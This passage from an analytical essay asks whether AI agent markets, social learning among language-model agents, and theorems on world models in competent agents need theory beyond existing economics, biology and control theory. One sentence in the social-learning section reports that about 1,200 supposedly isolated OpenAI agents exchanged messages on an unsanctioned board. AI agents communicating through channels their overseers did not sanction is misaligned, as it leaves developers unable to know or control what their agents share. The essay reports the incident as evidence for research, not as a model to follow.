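Zhou's phrase "tool economies" fits best where agents buy services from one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. In one example, two people's assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more.

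They classify such economies by whether someone designed them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how much events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a large, highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless people act to prevent it. But they give no unit for permeability and no law that includes it, so it doesn't yet define a regime.

Most of the ideas in their paper come from existing economics and philosophy. To divide computing power fairly, for example, they use an auction proposed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent gets the same budget, and the division counts as fair if nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. They also want payment to flow back along a chain of agents, so that an agent whose work helped another gets a share of the credit. Companies with suppliers already face a version of this hard accounting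 problem.

Economists also have a theory of technical standards. Tomašev and colleagues mention two for agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Without a standard, connecting every pair of 10 models and 1,000 tools takes 10,000 separate connections. With a shared standard, each model and tool needs only one, for a total of 1,010. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analysed this kind of benefit, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use compatible ones. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that such benefits can lock everyone into an inferior technology that happened to get an early lead, and neither his argument nor Katz and Shapiro's requires the users to be human.

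Agent markets might move too fast for existing theory to cover. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers generally blame on automated trading, and warn that agents negotiating at high speed could cause a similar collapse. This risk is real, but economists have been studying fast automated markets for more than a decade. The trading programs in those markets were much simpler than today's agents, though, and could not read a sales pitch or be persuaded to accept a bad deal.

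Later work has started to test agents as buyers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought from other agents. The simplest economic theory predicts that a buyer who can compare offers without effort will take the best one. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The simplest theory therefore fails the prediction test. But people also favour options near the top of a list, and economists account for this by adding limited attention or the effort of searching to the theory. If that correction also works for agents, only the size of the effect is new.

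The variable test has a similar result so far. Speed, unequal bargaining skill and the order of offers all affect agent markets, and economists already have theories that include each of them. An exception might be how easily one agent can manipulate another through text, which has no obvious counterpart in price theory.

Nobody has yet applied the boundary test, which would require a theory that predicts when ordinary market laws stop working as agents replace people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that methods developed for coordinating small groups may not suit the huge numbers of agents they expect. Economists could check whether market laws still hold by raising the share of AI buyers in a simulated market from zero to 100% and re-estimating the same supply-and-demand model at each stage. If the model kept predicting prices with only its constants changed, existing economics would cover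 tool economies. If it failed beyond some share of AI buyers even after refitting, and adding search costs and limited attention did not fix it, Zhou would have found a separate regime.

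## Whether social learning needs its own theory

Zhou's third example is social learning, or learning from other agents and their products. Suppose many agents book train tickets on a website that occasionally changes its layout. One agent works out the layout alone, by trial and error, and leaves notes. Another learns socially by reading those notes and books a ticket at the first attempt.

Coordination differs from social learning. Two agents coordinate when each does better by making the same choice as the other, whatever that choice is, as when both write dates with the day first. Agents that divide labour, with one looking up trains and another looking up hotels, need not learn anything from each other. A model may also know the website already because its training data described it. Every language model learns from human writing in this way, so this can't distinguish a new regime. But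 it does make social learning hard to detect, since agents may behave alike because one copied another or because they all had the same training. Researchers can tell which by changing what some agents do and seeing whether the rest follow.

Biologists and anthropologists had theories of social learning in people and animals long before language models existed, so the main question for Zhou's last example is whether those theories also apply to AI.

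### Rogers's model of copying

It seems obvious that copying should help a population, since copiers avoid the cost of finding things out. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that it need not. He imagined an animal whose environment is always in one of two states, each of which suits one of two behaviours. The right behaviour adds 1 to an animal's payoff and the wrong one subtracts 1, so a guess gains nothing on average. Some animals learn alone. They always find the right behaviour, but at a cost $c$. The others copy a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation there is a probability $u$ of a disturbance, which leaves the environment equally likely to be in either state. (It therefore actually changes state with probability $u/2$.)

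Let $u$ be 0.1 and $c$ be 0.3. An animal that learns alone always gets 0.7. A copier's payoff depends on how old its information is. It may have copied a copier, who copied another copier, and so on back to an animal that learned alone. If a share $p$ of the population copies, the chance that this happened $\tau$ generations ago is $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$. The information is still good if there has been no disturbance since, which has probability $(1-u)^\tau$, and otherwise it is no better than a guess. Adding up all the possible ages gives the copier's average payoff:

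$$V(p) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} p^{\tau-1}(1-p)(1-u)^\tau = \frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

When almost nobody copies, copying pays 0.9, which is better than learning alone. It pays 0.82 when half the population copies, and only 0.47 when nine in ten do, because so few animals are still checking the environment. Natural selection favours whichever method pays more, so the share of copiers settles where the two payoffs are equal. Setting $V(p)$ equal to $1-c$ gives

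$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)} = 1 - \frac{0.07}{0.27} \approx 0.74$$

So about 74% of the animals copy. The copiers behave correctly 85% of the time, and their losses from mistakes exactly cancel what they save by not learning for themselves. Everyone averages 0.7, the same as if nobody copied. Biologists call this Rogers's paradox.

The same formula shows what happens as learning alone becomes cheaper:

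| Cost of learning alone | Share who copy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 37% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 or less | 0% | 0.9 or more |

Copying disappears once $c$ falls to $u$, because the effort it saves is then not worth the risk of outdated information, even for the first copier. If a more capable agent can easily work out a new website, it has less reason to read another agent's notes. Greater capability can therefore end a regime as well as create one. Copying also disappears if the environment changes fast enough, which with $c$ at 0.3 means $u$ rising to 0.3. Agents that constantly rewrite the software other agents use might cause such a rise.

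### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers noted that the animals in his model don't prefer to copy successful individuals or useful behaviours, don't improve what they copy, and don't choose between copying and learning for themselves according to how good their information is. He thought any of these missing features might explain why human culture is so obviously useful. He also assumed that behaviours spread much faster than the share of copiers changes, and later simulations suggest that his result depends on this. The assumption is reasonable for genes but doubtful for AI, because a developer can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon.

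The best-known solution to Rogers' paradox is selective copying. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a strategy in which an animal copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour fails. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, compared this strategy with pure copying, pure individual learning and another mixed strategy in a simulated population spread over space.

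Rogers's numbers show how much selective copying can help. Suppose that every animal uses it and can check a copied behaviour accurately at a cost $k$. Everyone ends up behaving correctly, so the next generation copies something wrong only if the environment has just changed state, which has a probability of 0.05. The average payoff is then

$$1 - k - \frac{cu}{2} = 0.985 - k$$

If checking is free, that value is 0.985 instead of 0.7. Selective copying beats learning alone whenever $k$ is less than $c(1-u/2)$, which is 95% of the cost of learning alone.

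This changes the prediction about how capability affects copying among agents. If a better model reduces the effort of learning and the effort of checking by the same proportion, selective copying stays worthwhile however small both become. An agent that reuses another agent's program can often check it by running a few tests, so we should expect it to keep copying. Checking another agent's plan for a research project may take nearly as much work as making a new one, so agents could stop copying such plans. A theory from the 1980s and its extensions already include the variables that matter in both cases.

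Rogers warned that his model is probably a poor guide to behaviour whose success depends on what others do. Copying in his model becomes less useful as it spreads, whereas a convention such as driving on the left becomes more useful. Conventions need a different theory even when the learners are people.

### Conventions among language models

That theory uses the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name for something without a leader. Luc Steels developed an early version for artificial agents in the 1990s. Physicists later worked out how quickly a population should reach agreement, and experiments with human volunteers in 2015 confirmed that shared names can arise this way.

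In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the game. They tested four models, three from Meta's Llama family and one from Anthropic, in populations of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

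Every population settled on one letter, and did so within 15 rounds for every model except the oldest, Llama 2. The older theory's curve closely matched the models' progress towards agreement. Populations of 200 agents took about as many rounds to agree.

The theory was less accurate at predicting which letter would win. If the letters are equivalent, each should win equally often, but the populations strongly favoured some of them. This happened even with models that had no preference on their first move. With only two letters available, Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction and 48.7% in its second. By the third, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and M's advantage then grew as agents met others who were already using it.

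The cause was how the model responded to its record. After a success it nearly always kept the same letter, and after a failure it nearly always switched. But after two failures, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing only the model's first move would not have shown this difference.

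Ashery and colleagues rightly conclude that the group's bias isn't easy to deduce from isolated agents, but their own measurements suggest a way to do it. The 56.3% is the average of one agent's responses to the eight most likely records. With two letters and five remembered interactions, there are 1,024 complete records, so a researcher could measure one agent's response to each and calculate what the group would do. With ten letters, there are 10 billion. The group's behaviour still follows from the individual's in principle, but the calculation soon becomes impossible in practice, which is the kind of separation that matters for Zhou's forecast.

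The researchers also added agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. This test gave the experiment's clearest evidence of social learning, because the other agents changed their behaviour only after seeing what the added agents did. Earlier theories put the share needed to overturn a convention between 10% and 40%, and a similar experiment with people found 25%.

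A simple rule shows where numbers like these come from. Suppose that each ordinary agent uses whichever letter its last five partners used most. If a share $x$ of all moves use the new letter, an ordinary agent picks it with probability

$$f(x) = 10x^3(1-x)^2 + 5x^4(1-x) + x^5$$

If a share $m$ of the population always uses the new letter, the overall share using it, $x$, settles where $x = m + (1-m)f(x)$. For $m$ below about 0.165, this equation has a solution with $x$ well under one half, so the old convention survives. Above that value, the only solution is $x = 1$, so everyone switches. In a population of 24, four committed agents would be enough to cause this.

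The language models' thresholds ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%. The majority rule can't explain the 67% threshold, because under that rule a committed group larger than half the population always wins. Both extremes make sense if the model is biased towards one letter. A few agents can then tip the population towards that letter, while even a large group may fail to move the population away from it. With Llama 3.1, some populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

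Theorists can add a fixed preference to the naming game, which then predicts faster agreement on the preferred name. But in these populations an agent's preference depended on what it remembered, so the theory needs another variable, which researchers should also look for in people. However, the agents were identical models choosing meaningless letters, and real conventions among varied agents might behave more like those of human groups.

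### When a larger team helps

Developers often use groups of agents to divide up work rather than to have the agents learn from one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to find a law for when this helps. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic six sets of tasks, both alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Decentralised teams debated, centralised teams reported to a coordinator, and hybrid teams did both. A single agent had the same total computing budget as a team. The table gives average success rates.

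| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was almost exactly zero. Financial questions split easily because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess its operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team used its budget on messages about who would do what. Independent teams did worst in Minecraft, succeeding only 17% of the time.

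Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, better models would make teams unnecessary on more and more of today's tasks, much as easier learning ends copying in Rogers's model. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. When the researchers accounted for correlation among results from the same set of tasks, the term for diminishing returns from adding agents had a p-value of 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The term that did pass shows only that systems do better on tasks that a single agent finds easier. The single-agent success rate also can't be the whole explanation. In the table, single agents succeeded about 35% of the time on both financial analysis and command-line tasks, but using a team nearly doubled the success rate on financial analysis and barely changed it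 on command-line tasks.

The researchers fitted a formula with 20 parameters to all 260 combinations of model, team and task. On combinations held back from the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success. A version with four parameters, which used the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. So measuring how much the agents talked, overlapped and passed on errors added almost nothing to the predictions. The formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of the held-back cases, but it had been fitted using other results from the same sets of tasks. It predicted success rates poorly on a set of tasks that wasn't used in the fitting.

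The formula also failed to identify the best kind of team for newer models. The researchers tested it on web research with GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0. For all three, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and another kind of team beat them every time. The formula gave identical predictions for the three models because they had the same general ability score, but on their own they succeeded 45%, 36% and 34% of the time. A formula like this is useful for summarising one experiment, but it isn't yet a general law of how agent teams perform.

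Older ideas about human teams may explain as much. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Four people can form six pairs and eight people can form 28, so talking soon takes more time than working. In the 2026 paper, groups of agents built web applications. As the groups grew, each agent at first used fewer tokens, then the savings shrank, and finally coordination dominated. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

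But one formula can produce all three stages. Suppose that the agents share 64 units of work equally and that each agent spends one unit on coordination for every agent in the group. The cost per agent is then

$$\text{cost}(n) = \frac{64}{n} + n$$

This falls from 34 units with two agents to 20 with four and 16 with eight, then rises to 20 with 16 and 34 with 32. The three stages are parts of one curve and don't have separate laws. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) takes the borrowing further and recommends using research on how firms grow as a guide to enlarging groups of agents.

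### A social network for agents

Larger groups of agents now interact with no shared task. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the site's first eight months, in which 184,909 agents wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and compared the results with earlier studies of people on Reddit and Twitter.

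Many of the patterns were familiar. A few posts attracted huge discussions while most got little attention, and new comments tailed off as a post aged, roughly as they do among people. Each exponent in the next table is the power to which one quantity must be raised to be roughly proportional to another.

| Pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes as discussions grow | about 1 | 0.79 |
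| Direct replies as discussions grow | about 1 | 1.03 |
| Growth of a discussion as it ages | about −1 | −1.23 |

Among people, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but among agents it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and none removed the difference. The last row also contains a less obvious difference. With an exponent of −1, a ten-hour-old discussion grows at a tenth of the proportional rate of a one-hour-old one, while with −1.23 it grows at about a seventeenth.

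The same pattern can also have different causes. On Reddit, Twitter and Moltbook, discussions with longer chains of replies tend to be narrower, and the exponent of this relation is nearly the same on all three. The relation could arise if each comment attracted replies independently, with depth and width both growing as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, however, the chains hardly lengthened as discussions grew. Most were about three replies deep, and nearly all the growth was in width. A researcher who looked only at the shared exponent might wrongly conclude that the agents' conversations had grown through independent replies of this kind. These results leave out the largest discussions, which contain about 62% of all comments.

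*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on the site for a month. It reports that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. This looks like social learning, but it's hard to be sure from observation alone. The agents run on language models trained on human writing, including online discussions, so they may already have known how members of such communities behave.

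Some of the humanlike patterns on Moltbook may also come from people. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts then registered, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), however, describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Other patterns may come from the site's design, since a feed that favours new or popular posts would concentrate attention whether its readers were people or agents.

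Agents can start to communicate without a site built for them. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A theory of social learning therefore can't assume that developers will always know which agents can learn from which others.

### How far human and animal theories transfer

The older theories have done fairly well on the prediction test. The naming game predicted how language models would reach agreement, and the forum studies found laws of the same general form as those for people, with different exponents that can be refitted. The human threshold of 25% for a committed minority doesn't apply to language models, and no single figure can replace it, because the threshold depends on the model and the convention.

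The variable test gives Zhou more support. One new variable is how a model's preferences depend on its record, and another is how alike the agents are. Rogers assumed that animals that learn alone always find the right answer. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then an agent that checks its information with another copy will learn nothing. Twenty-four people would be less likely to make all the same mistakes. Mixing different models should reduce this problem, though even separately trained models may resemble one another. Biologists can treat likeness as a variable too, but it has a much wider range in AI, where a developer can make a thousand exact copies.

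Rogers's model does unusually well on the boundary test because it predicts how low the effort of exploring must be before copying should stop. Researchers could check this with the ticket website by letting each agent choose between exploring the site and reading notes, while varying the effort exploring takes and how often the layout changes. Agents that can't check the notes should stop using them when the effort of exploring falls to the rate at which the layout changes. If agents can check the notes, they should keep using them until checking takes nearly as much effort as exploring. If neither prediction held, even after the researchers allowed for misread notes and shared mistakes, a theory made for animals would lack something important about agents.

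Until someone finds such a failure, social learning in AI looks more like a new application of existing theories than a reason to invent one. As with agent markets, AI researchers may have to learn several theories they could once ignore, and in that sense Zhou's pluralism would grow. But a law of conventions that holds for both people and language models is the kind of law Fodor had in mind when he wrote about money, because it covers things that work in entirely different ways. Science as a whole would apply its old theories to new subjects without needing a new theory for each.

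## The argument that competence forces a common structure

The naming game predicts how fast language models agree on a name because it leaves out what the players are made of. Zhou's opponents want theories of single agents that leave this out too. If every agent that does well on many tasks must know certain things about its surroundings, a theory of what it must know covers language models, chess programs and animals. More capable agents do well on more tasks, which leaves them less room to differ, so AI systems should become easier to cover with one theory as they become more capable.

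The argument has to show that competent agents must share a structure, not only that they can. Control theorists have known for decades that an agent can act optimally by planning with a model of its surroundings, so a model is sufficient, but it may not be necessary. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots could act intelligently by responding directly to the world, without any internal picture of it. Ruling this out would require a selection theorem, a proof that competence requires a particular internal feature. John Wentworth set out a programme for finding such proofs in *Selection Theorems* (2021).

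### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The best-known early attempt came from control theory. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that any regulator as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match.

Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. It succeeds by making the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose it is 0, 10 or 20 degrees outside and a heater can add 20, 10 or 0 degrees. A regulator that matches the heater to the weather always keeps the room at 20 degrees. The simplest successful regulator uses only one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule for choosing actions a model of the system.

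But such a rule need not predict anything. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that reinforcement learning researchers would call it a policy, not a model. The rule can even be constant. If a building is so well insulated that the room stays at 20 degrees in any weather with the heater off, the best and simplest regulator is a switch stuck at "off", which is a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition. Because only the predictability of the temperature counts, a regulator that always leaves the room at 5 degrees does as well as one that always leaves it at 20.

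Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original good regulator paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, raises the same objection to a related result in control theory. He argues that a real model has to make predictions about the system in a form the agent can use.

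### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of estimated probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The stuck switch can't meet this definition. The paper proves that anyone who can question a sufficiently competent agent can work out these probabilities, to within a known error, from its choices alone.

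The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state completely, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals that it must reach in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

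An agent is competent if its chance of success on every goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is a form of regret. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must succeed at least 40% of the time.

To see how the extraction works, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot an either-or goal involving 20 pushes. Before making them, the robot must raise its left arm to commit to the door opening at most $k$ times, or its right arm to commit to more than $k$.

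| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | More than 4 |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | At most 6 |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | At most 7 |

A perfect agent switches arms when $k$ reaches 6. The researcher divides 6 by 20 to get 0.3, the true probability, without looking inside the robot or watching the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

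The method also works on much worse agents. A robot with a regret of 0.5 can choose the less likely option only if it is at least half as likely as the other. That is true when $k$ is 5 or 6 but not when it is 4 or 7. The robot therefore switches at 5, 6 or 7, and the researcher's estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

### How the error depends on competence and depth

For any regret below 1 and any depth above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the extracted estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

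$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The goal has depth 41 because each of the 20 pushes needs two subgoals, one for getting to the door and one for the result, and the raised arm adds one more. The next table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Succeeds as often as possible | Half as often | A tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
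| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Deeper goals can make up for poor reliability. By this bound, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 must know as much as a perfect agent at depth 101. The bound is often loose. For the sticky door, it allows an error of 0.145 at a regret of 0.5, but the robot's choices keep the error to 0.05. For nearly perfect agents and long goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

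Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000, a perfect agent at depth 101 could be off by 0.0045, more than four times that probability. So a competent agent can have a lot of information about what usually happens but almost none about rare accidents.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and queried them about goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. For the most trained agents, querying deeper goals helped up to a depth of about 100 and hardly at all after that, probably because the agents had no more knowledge to extract.

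These agents already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but not that agents built without a model acquire one. The paper supports that last claim only with its proof.

### Bets, memory and average regret

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, fails badly at some tasks, and sees only a small part of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues left the last of these problems, partial observation, open. Nayebi (2026) addresses all three in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. He allows random choices and requires low regret only on average over a specified set of tasks, so the agent may do badly on some of them.

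He turns prediction into bets. Suppose the robot faces a closed door with an unreliable lock. Earlier, it saw a guard either lock or unlock the door, which now looks the same in both cases. A push opens the door with probability 0.8 if the guard unlocked it and 0.2 if the guard locked it. The robot has to bet on whether the next push will open the door.

A robot that remembers what the guard did bets yes after the unlocking and no after the locking, and wins 80% of the time. A robot that has forgotten must bet the same way in both cases. If it bets yes with probability $q$ and the two histories are equally common, its chance of winning is

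$$\tfrac12\big[0.8q + 0.2(1-q)\big] + \tfrac12\big[0.2q + 0.8(1-q)\big] = \tfrac12$$

The result doesn't depend on $q$, so guessing at random doesn't help. The forgetful robot wins half its bets instead of 80%, which is a regret of $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$. Low regret therefore requires memory. An agent whose average regret over many such pairs of histories is 0.0375 can confuse the two histories in at most one pair in ten.

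A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the share of bets the agent gets wrong. A wrong bet lowers its chance of winning by the gap between the two options' chances. Suppose this gap is always at least 0.4, as with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent's chance of winning is on average 0.02 below the best possible. If $w$ is the share of bets it gets wrong, $0.4w$ can be no more than 0.02, so at most 5% of its bets are wrong.

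Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate, and he defines the margin $m$ as the distance of the chances from one half. His formula is

$$w = \delta\,\frac{1+2m}{4m}$$

A margin of 0.4 in this sense means chances of 0.9 and 0.1. If every bet has at least that margin and the average regret is 0.02, at most 2.25% of the bets are wrong. But if only one bet in ten has a margin that large, the agent could make all its mistakes on those bets and get up to 22.5% of them wrong.

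Bets like these reveal only which outcome is more likely, because the agent should bet yes whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. For example, ten lotteries could have evenly spaced chances of winning from 5% to 95%. If the event's probability is 0.72, a perfect agent prefers betting on it to entering seven of the lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly if the agent makes small mistakes. At an average regret of 0.02, the typical (root-mean-square) error could be as large as 0.21.

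Using average regret weakens the guarantee even when the agent sees everything. Deep enough goals make the error arbitrarily small in Richens's theorem, but in Nayebi's the upper bound on the error never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals, because the agent may be failing at the tasks that would have revealed what it knows.

Nayebi's other results cover more than memory. One concerns conditions that change which choices are best across many tasks. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example that when a predator is nearby, an animal should change both where it forages and how it goes home. The animal still needs some internal record of the danger after the predator disappears from view.

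The result most useful to Zhou's opponents is about two agents that do the same tasks almost perfectly. If neither keeps distinctions that the tasks don't require, their memories must sort past events into exactly the same groups. One robot might store "unlocked" and "locked" where another stores 1 and 0, but each robot's labels can always be translated into the other's.

### Another route to the same conclusion

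Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, separately extended Richens's theorem, keeping the requirement that the agent do well on every goal. For agents that choose at random, his proof requires regret below 0.5, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two options would get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

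He also found a simpler kind of question, in which a researcher asks the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures instead of asking how many pushes out of 20 will succeed. With the sticky door, two successes in a row (9%) are more likely than ten failures in a row (2.8%), but three successes (2.7%) are slightly less likely. A researcher can use a perfect agent's answers to these two questions alone to place the probability of success between 0.245 and 0.302. For agents that don't choose at random, the error falls roughly as $\log n/n$, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to $n$.

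In his odder result, for partial observation, an optimal agent must know the true probabilities of moving between states even if they all look the same. This is possible because his goals refer to the real states, so the agent can succeed without ever finding out that it has. After its first choice, it can do no better than wander at random until it comes back to the door. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if goals refer to what the agent can see. Nayebi's bets do refer to what the agent will see, and he concludes only that it must predict its observations, not that it must know the hidden rules that produce them. So what a competent agent must know depends on how researchers define its goals.

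### Where world models become necessary

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at one-step goals without any world model. Suppose two buttons light a lamp with the same probability. An agent that has to light the lamp on the next step does as well as possible by pressing either one, whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. Nayebi gives the example of a thermostat, which can control the temperature by reacting to the current reading, without predicting anything.

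Both sides can cite this result. Zhou can take it to show that longer tasks add a new variable, the accuracy of the agent's world model, which a theory of thermostats doesn't need. His opponents can answer that one theory covers both the thermostat and the planner and predicts where world models become necessary. Predicting that point is the boundary test, and the theory does well on it, much as the equation for the two-weight network did.

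The opponents have the better case. The boundary separates agents by what they must know, but that alone doesn't make two regimes, because the theorems don't imply that an agent's success rate follows a new law once it needs a world model.

Length is also only a rough guide to where the boundary lies, which depends on how finely the tasks make the agent compare probabilities. By Nayebi's lottery method, even a single push of the door can force an agent to know a probability, because it has to compare that probability with ten others. The long goals in Richens's proof have the same effect by making the agent compare many different counts. However, an agent that only ever follows one fixed recipe of a thousand reliable steps needs to know little beyond the recipe. METR's time horizons measure something different, so a 12-hour horizon does not convert directly into a depth.

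An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt adds another limit. If a lamp and a buzzer always go on together, an agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know this to predict what the buzzer will do. As Richens and colleagues point out, adapting to a changed world therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. A theory that ranks kinds of competence by the knowledge they require is close to what Zhou's opponents want.

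### Information without a mechanism

The theorems establish what information an agent has, but not how it stores or uses it. The 20-state test world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 20 attempts, $k$ can take 21 values, which makes 42,000 either-or goals. One agent could achieve all of them optimally using a table with the right first action for each goal, plus 400 entries for getting from any state to any other. Another could store the 2,000 transition probabilities and calculate its choices as needed.

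A researcher would extract the same world model from both agents, but the agents would behave differently if the world changed. The planner could correct one probability and adjust all its plans, while someone would have to rewrite many of the table's entries. By Thobani's standard, the table has no model, since it never makes a prediction that it could use. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. To explain how agents learn, recover from errors or choose tools, researchers may still need one theory for the table and another for the planner.

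Zhou's opponents can reply that a general theory doesn't have to describe mechanisms. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines, for example, doesn't describe their parts. Storing every answer in a table also becomes impossible as the number of goals grows. By Cifuentes's formula, the number of goals of depth 3 in a world with only two states and two actions has more than 1,200 digits. An agent that could handle that many goals would have to calculate its answers from something smaller than a table.

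This second reply seems right for very general agents, but it relies on a memory limit that none of these theorems includes. Researchers might also learn something about mechanism from a theorem about the smallest agent that can reach a given level of competence.

### Different tasks and different codes

An agent needs to make only the distinctions its tasks test. A perfect chess program and a perfect translator could therefore satisfy the theorems and have almost no structure in common. Nayebi stresses that different tasks select for different structures. Zhou could say the same of his three regimes, since agents that trade must predict prices and agents that learn from others must predict who is reliable. Each new setting would therefore require agents to have some new structure.

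The opponents' best answer is that AGI-level systems, by definition, do most kinds of cognitive work, so their tasks overlap much more than those of a chess program and a translator. This is plausible, and it implies that agents should grow more alike as they become more general. But the remaining principle is only that competent agents know what their tasks require, and scientists have to study the tasks to find out what that is. A theory of trading agents, for example, would consist of this principle and a lot of economics.

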